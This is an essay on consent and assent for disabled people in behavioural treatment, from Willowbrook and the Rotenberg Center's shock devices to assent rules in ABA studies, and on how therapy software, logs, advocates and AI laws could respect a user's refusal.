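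From the 1950s to the 1970s, researchers at Willowbrook State School in New York infected hundreds of disabled children with hepatitis by feeding them samples from the feces of children who already had it. Saul Krugman, who directed the research, defended it partly by arguing that the parents had consented. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* (Mead Jasperse and Kelly, 2023) suggests that parents believed signing would move their children to the top of the school's long waiting list. They also may not have fully understood the risks.

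Parents face a much milder version of this pressure when a clinic offers them an app because the wait for a therapist is two years. They may be right to accept, but their consent shows only that they preferred the app to nothing.

### The shock device at the Judge Rotenberg Center

The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Canton, Massachusetts, is a private, taxpayer-funded school for disabled children and adults. According to WGBH (2020), no other school in the United States uses electric shocks to control behavior. Some residents wear a backpack of batteries wired to electrodes on their skin, and staff trigger a shock when they see a behavior they want to stop. Behavior analysts call this punishment, meaning a consequence that makes a behavior less likely to recur. The device uses no AI, but it is a hard test case for consent because families and judges have approved its use.

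Some relatives and the school's administrators regard the device as the only way to control some aggressive or self-injurious behavior, according to the University of Delaware's Center for Disabilities Studies. In an account carried by PureSource News, which summarizes other outlets' reporting, the school's director, Glenda Crookes, described a resident who had spent seven years under constant restraint. Crookes said that within 30 days of starting the shocks, he no longer needed restraints or medication and went to his sister's bat mitzvah. If her account is accurate, his mother had a strong reason to agree to the shocks, even though Crookes admits they are painful.

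The school also needs a judge's approval for each resident. Massachusetts judges decide such cases by substituted judgment, asking what the resident would choose if competent. In 2021 the school was using the device with 51 residents, all adults, according to Disability Scoop's *Court Throws Out FDA Ban On Shock Devices* (2021). A school spokesperson more recently put the number at 54 out of 347.

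A judge can approve a treatment plan that includes shocks but isn't there when staff give them. Aleyda Martinez, a former resident, said that staff routinely shocked her for speaking out about mistreatment and for speaking Spanish. Fortune (2021) describes a video in which a student received 30 shocks over seven hours. His mother sued for malpractice and settled in 2012. According to news coverage of the trial, staff gave the first shock because he hadn't taken off his coat. A parent who agrees to shocks for eye-gouging hasn't agreed to shocks for keeping a coat on, and may never learn of them.

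### The ban that has not taken effect

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, considered whether the risks of shock devices used to treat self-injury and aggression were acceptable, regardless of who had consented. In March 2020 it banned the devices, citing burns, tissue damage, depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. It had banned only two other kinds of device before, as Li, Siddiqui and Gibbs (2022) point out in *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*. The FDA's rule, *Banned Devices; Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior*, covered devices already in use but gave current users time to change treatment.

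A federal appeals court voted two to one in July 2021 to overturn the ban. The FDA had left similar devices legal for other purposes, such as helping people stop smoking. The majority held that banning a device for one use and not another amounted to regulating the practice of medicine, which the agency has no power to do. The court did not declare the shocks safe.

Congress gave the FDA that authority in late 2022, and the agency proposed the ban again in March 2024. Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) reported that a final rule was due in May 2026. The month ended without a decision, according to JBizNews' *As FDA misses deadline on electric shock ban, disability advocates speak out*. The device remained legal 13 years after the FDA began trying to ban it. The agency had also missed its own end-of-2019 deadline for the first ban.

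Massachusetts has also tried to stop the shocks, but a 1987 consent decree, a court-approved settlement between the state and the school, permits them. In September 2023 the state's highest court refused to lift the decree. According to the American Bar Association's ABA Journal, the court wanted new legislation, stronger evidence that shocks fall outside the accepted standard of care, or proof that the state was acting in good faith.

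The families' best argument against a ban is that their relatives could go back to restraints and heavy medication. But people with equally dangerous behavior live in every other state, and no institution there uses the device. Some of them may be restrained or sedated, so this doesn't prove that every Rotenberg resident would do well without shocks, but it is hard to believe that about 50 people, all at the same school, have no alternative. *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* notes that the Association for Behavior Analysis International, a leading professional body, now opposes the practice. A guardian's consent should not be enough for such a painful procedure when the profession that invented it has turned against it.

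### Asking the person as well

Caregivers can seek the person's own assent as well as a guardian's consent, and the person can withdraw that assent at any moment. Withdrawal has a precedent in the Nuremberg Code, a set of research ethics rules that judges drew up in 1947 after the trial of Nazi doctors. The Code lets subjects end an experiment when continuing seems impossible to them.

Behavior analysts have weaker obligations. Their ethics code requires them to obtain assent only "when applicable" and leaves the details to service organizations or research committees. Of 187 behavior-analytic studies that used assent procedures, only 28 described them in detail, so a therapist who wanted to copy the others would have had to guess what counted as a refusal.

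Before the session, staff should agree on which signs of consent or refusal they will look for. *Before the Potty Party* (Hollins, Perez et al., 2025) lists several options for toilet training. Staff can ask the child, watch whether he walks into the bathroom willingly, let him put a happy or sad face on a chart, or have him try a small part of the procedure first. They should also explain the training in a way he can understand, for example with pictures.

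*Improving Use of Social Communicative Gestures by Children with Autism* (Barall and Shillingsburg, 2026) gives an unusually precise stopping rule. At a university clinic in Nebraska, therapists taught 12 autistic children aged 3 to 11 to request things by pointing. A child assented by coming to the teaching area and staying within six feet of it, or by communicating "yes". Refusing to come, moving away or communicating "no" counted as withdrawing assent.

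The therapists started a session only if the child assented, and they kept watching for signs that he had withdrawn his assent. If he withdrew it, he got a break of up to five minutes away from the area while they reassessed what might motivate him. If he still didn't want to return, they ended the session and tried again at the next scheduled one.

Nine of the 12 children learned to point, which is a useful skill for someone with few words. All 12 assented at the start of every session. The therapists recorded just one withdrawal in 425 teaching sessions, by a four-year-old boy who stopped after three of the session's five trials. (The article's average of 0.92 percent of sessions per child seems to be an error. The boy's rate was 1.64 percent and the other 11 children had none, which averages 0.14 percent.)

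### What one refusal in 425 sessions means

The children may well have enjoyed themselves, since the sessions lasted only five to ten minutes and involved toys or snacks they liked. But the definition of withdrawal could have missed some refusals. Ten of the 12 children began with full physical prompts, in which an adult held the child's hand, separated the index finger and lifted the arm toward the item. A child who pulled her hand back or cried but stayed near the table would not have counted as withdrawing. Children who can barely gesture also have trouble communicating "no", so leaving was their most realistic way to refuse.

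Staying is ambiguous too, because a child may have stayed for the toys on the table. She could want the bubbles but dislike having her arm moved, and the record would show only that she stayed. A second observer scored about a third of the trials and almost always agreed with the first about whether a child had pointed. Barall and Shillingsburg report no similar check on assent.

Three children assented throughout 47 to 50 sessions each but never learned to point. A limit of 50 sessions, which the researchers had set in advance, ended the teaching. Two of the children reached it, and staff stopped the third shortly before. The limit protected these children better than the assent procedure did.

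The way staff record assent can also distort the results. Hollins and colleagues suggest that staff could divide toilet training into 30-second intervals and record whether the child showed assent or refusal in each one. With this method, a behavior usually counts if it occurs at any point in the interval. A boy who walks calmly to the bathroom for five seconds and then cries for 25 would therefore get a mark for assent. A more cautious clinic would count any interval that contained a refusal as a refusal.

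The researchers also recommend making the bathroom more pleasant to gain a child's assent, which is kind if the flush frightens him. But if the bathroom becomes the only place where he can use a tablet, going there shows that he wants the tablet. Letting him use it elsewhere too would make his choice more informative, but it would also make the tablet a weaker reward.

### Whether software can recognize a refusal

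A therapy robot could easily follow the Nebraska clinic's rule by waiting until a child came over, pausing when she left, and ending the session if she hadn't returned in five minutes. The rule is harder to apply to continuous monitoring, because to infer from a girl's face or voice that she has had enough, the robot needs a camera or microphone, which may be the thing she objects to. A boy who has covered a camera shouldn't have to uncover it so that the system can check whether he objects. Inferring his emotions could also be illegal in European schools.

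A stop button, a picture card or a removable watch gives clearer information about whether a user consents, with less surveillance. Developers could also make the software treat a covered camera or a discarded watch as a possible refusal, so that it pauses and alerts a caregiver instead of logging noncompliance. Seizure alarms and location watches need different rules, because pausing them could be dangerous.

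Software that does infer refusal should pause even when it is far from certain. Suppose a needless pause costs 1 unit and ignoring a real refusal costs 9, and the software estimates the probability of refusal at *p*. The expected cost of pausing is 1 − *p*, and the expected cost of continuing is 9*p*. Pausing is better whenever

1 − *p* < 9*p*, or *p* > 0.1

With these invented numbers, the software should pause if there is more than a 10 percent chance that the child is refusing. A developer who chose the seemingly natural threshold of 50 percent would be treating a five-minute interruption as just as serious as overriding a child's refusal.

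*Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* gives the example of therapists who record an autistic client's "no" as noncompliance but would call the same answer from anyone else self-advocacy. Software trained on those records will learn to label refusals as behavior to reduce.

Sensors can't detect unwillingness in a person who has learned that refusing is useless. A boy who has spent years in compliance training may walk to the table as promptly as a boy who loves the lesson. Mathur and colleagues want therapists to reinforce the withdrawal of assent, which means that saying no should reliably get the person what they asked for. Caregivers could also test whether a person can refuse at all. For example, they could offer a woman a song that everyone knows she hates. If she accepts it, her acceptance of the robot's exercises is weak evidence that she wants them.

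A person's choices can reveal more about what she wants than her silence can. McComas and colleagues recommend concurrent-chain procedures, in which a person repeatedly chooses between options that each lead to a different activity. A child might pick a blue card for practice with a robot, a green card for practice with her teacher or a white card for no practice. The cards should change position each time, in case she always takes the one on the left. A child who picked the white card nine times out of ten would have made her opinion clear without speaking, but the test works only if the adults let her skip practice when she picks it. A tablet could run this procedure without a camera.

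### Lost teaching time and safety

Teachers may object that a child who can stop any lesson will learn little. McComas and colleagues advise finding out what would make the child willing to take part, for instance by changing the materials or the order of the tasks. They acknowledge that most of their suggestions are untested.

In the Nebraska study, the single withdrawal lost only two trials out of more than 2,100. A boy who refuses every reading lesson would lose more teaching, since his lessons have no bubbles and he needs many more of them. Small changes can still help. Hollins and colleagues describe a toilet-training study in which one child's problem behavior increased when scheduled sits began, then decreased after staff cut the sits from five minutes to three.

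Some refusals can't be final. Hollins and colleagues mention a child who protests about going to the dentist to have a rotten tooth pulled. Stitches and bathing raise the same issue. Caregivers are right to go ahead when waiting would cause serious harm and they have no gentler way to prevent it. The dentist should still explain what will happen, numb the tooth and let the child hold a parent's hand.

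Toilet training is harder to judge because it matters a great deal but can usually wait a month. A parent may want to continue while the child protests on the toilet. Hollins and colleagues recommend that the therapist warn parents beforehand that training will stop if protests exceed a set limit. Agreeing on the limit in advance is sensible because a tired adult who has already spent three hours on training is in a poor position to choose one. Hollins and colleagues also recommend recording which parts a child accepts, since he might be happy to sit but refuse the extra drinks.

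Software could apply the same principle by asking for a reason whenever a caregiver overrides a refusal, and saving the answer. A caregiver could easily justify overriding a girl's refusal ten times to keep her out of traffic, but would find it harder to justify ten overrides to keep her hands still.

### What the law prohibits

Besides its ban on inferring emotions in schools, the European Union's AI Act more broadly bars companies and deployers from using AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The rule covers systems whose aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else. It doesn't require proof that anyone meant to cause harm. It has applied since February 2025 and carries the same maximum fine as the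 emotion ban.

The European Commission's guidelines give the example of an AI toy that encourages children to attempt increasingly risky challenges. If a child broke an arm, that would clearly be significant harm. It would be harder to make that case against most of the systems that caregivers use. Suppose an app rewards an autistic girl for not flapping her hands, and by 16 she is exhausted from hiding her traits. The law's preamble recognizes that harm can accumulate over time, but a regulator would have to show that the app was likely to cause such harm. The research linking masking to distress can't establish that, and few trials of autism treatments assess harm, so a high legal threshold for harm gives little protection here.

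The preamble also states that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation, that follows medical standards. One such standard is explicit consent from patients or their legal representatives. For therapy, the ban therefore relies partly on a guardian's consent, which may be inadequate.

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which can keep up a humanlike relationship with a user over many conversations. California's law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies must have and publish a procedure for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm, including referral to crisis services. They must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could think otherwise. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material, and the chatbot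 must by default remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a suicide protocol and regular reminders that the chatbot is not a person. Washington State's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require companies to stop their chatbots from feigning loneliness or guilt when a minor wants to end a conversation. This is close to a legal right to withdraw assent, although a company can comply and still make the chatbot so entertaining that few teenagers want to stop.

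These laws are a reasonable response to the risk that a company will exploit a lonely teenager, but they offer little protection when a caregiver or school has chosen a bad goal. A homework assistant that never acts as a companion probably falls outside California's definition, even if a teacher has told it to praise students for keeping their hands still. The special protections apply only to minors, so an adult with an intellectual disability gets only the general ones.

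### Checks that do not depend on the deployer

An outside advocate can help where the law is too general, provided that the deployer doesn't pay or choose the advocate. England and Wales already require an independent advocate for some major decisions about people who lack capacity and have no suitable friend or relative to consult. In 1975, after the abuses at Willowbrook became public, the US Congress created a network of disability advocacy agencies that can enter institutions and investigate abuse. One of them, Disability Rights California, signed comments that supported the FDA's proposed shock ban and argued that no reliable evidence shows long-term benefits from the shocks.

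Advocates in the Rotenberg case have opposed the shocks for years without being able to stop them. An advocate for someone steered by software would therefore need the power to suspend the software while a complaint is open. Evidence for such advocates comes mainly from individual cases, and appointing one for every reminder app would be wasteful. They make most sense when a system uses punishment, follows someone all day or overrides repeated refusals.

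A log lets a steered user or an advocate check what happened, but it is much less useful to them if only the deployer can open it. The seven-hour video of Rotenberg Center staff shocking a student in 2002 shows how valuable a record can be. The public didn't see the footage until the trial in 2012. Without it, the student would have had to persuade a jury with little more than his own account.

Logs can become another form of surveillance, so they should record what the system and the caregivers did, such as prompts, alerts and overrides, and as little as possible of the user's private life. For a boy who can't read, the log could be a row of pictures, one for each time the app sent information to his teacher. There is little research on whether users would look at such a log or understand it, so developers should test that before relying on it.

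The evidence for monitoring adverse events is better. Sandbank and colleagues' review of autism treatments suggested that researchers who look for problems are more likely to find them. A school could ask each week about sleep, crying, fear and attempts to avoid the device, and send the answers to someone outside the school. A rise in nightmares would not prove that the app caused them, but it would be a good reason to pause the app and see whether they stopped.

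California will begin collecting a limited form of this information in July 2027, when companion chatbot companies will have to start reporting each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret, since a high figure could mean that many users were distressed or that the company was careful to refer them.

Review dates work best when something happens automatically if nobody acts. The FDA's deadlines have passed repeatedly and the shocks have continued. The 1987 consent decree was still protecting the use of shocks 36 years later. The Nebraska clinic's limit of 50 sessions worked better because teaching then ended unless the child had learned to point. An app for calm hands could switch itself off after eight weeks, and the teacher would have to ask the pupil and his parents before turning it back on.

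An off switch has to be within the user's reach and work without an adult's permission. The user also must not lose anything by using it, such as a reward or a turn on the computer. The CalmReminder watch doesn't meet these conditions because stopping a recording requires a PIN. The Nebraska results suggest that letting children stop can have few drawbacks, but they don't show how often children would press a button if they had one. Researchers could easily test this by giving half the users a stop button and comparing distress, learning and time in use between the two groups.

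Safety devices may need a switch that reduces monitoring without ending it. The boy who shouted at his mother not to follow him could press a button that hid his location for half an hour unless he approached a busy road. She would know he had pressed it and could ask him about it when he got home.
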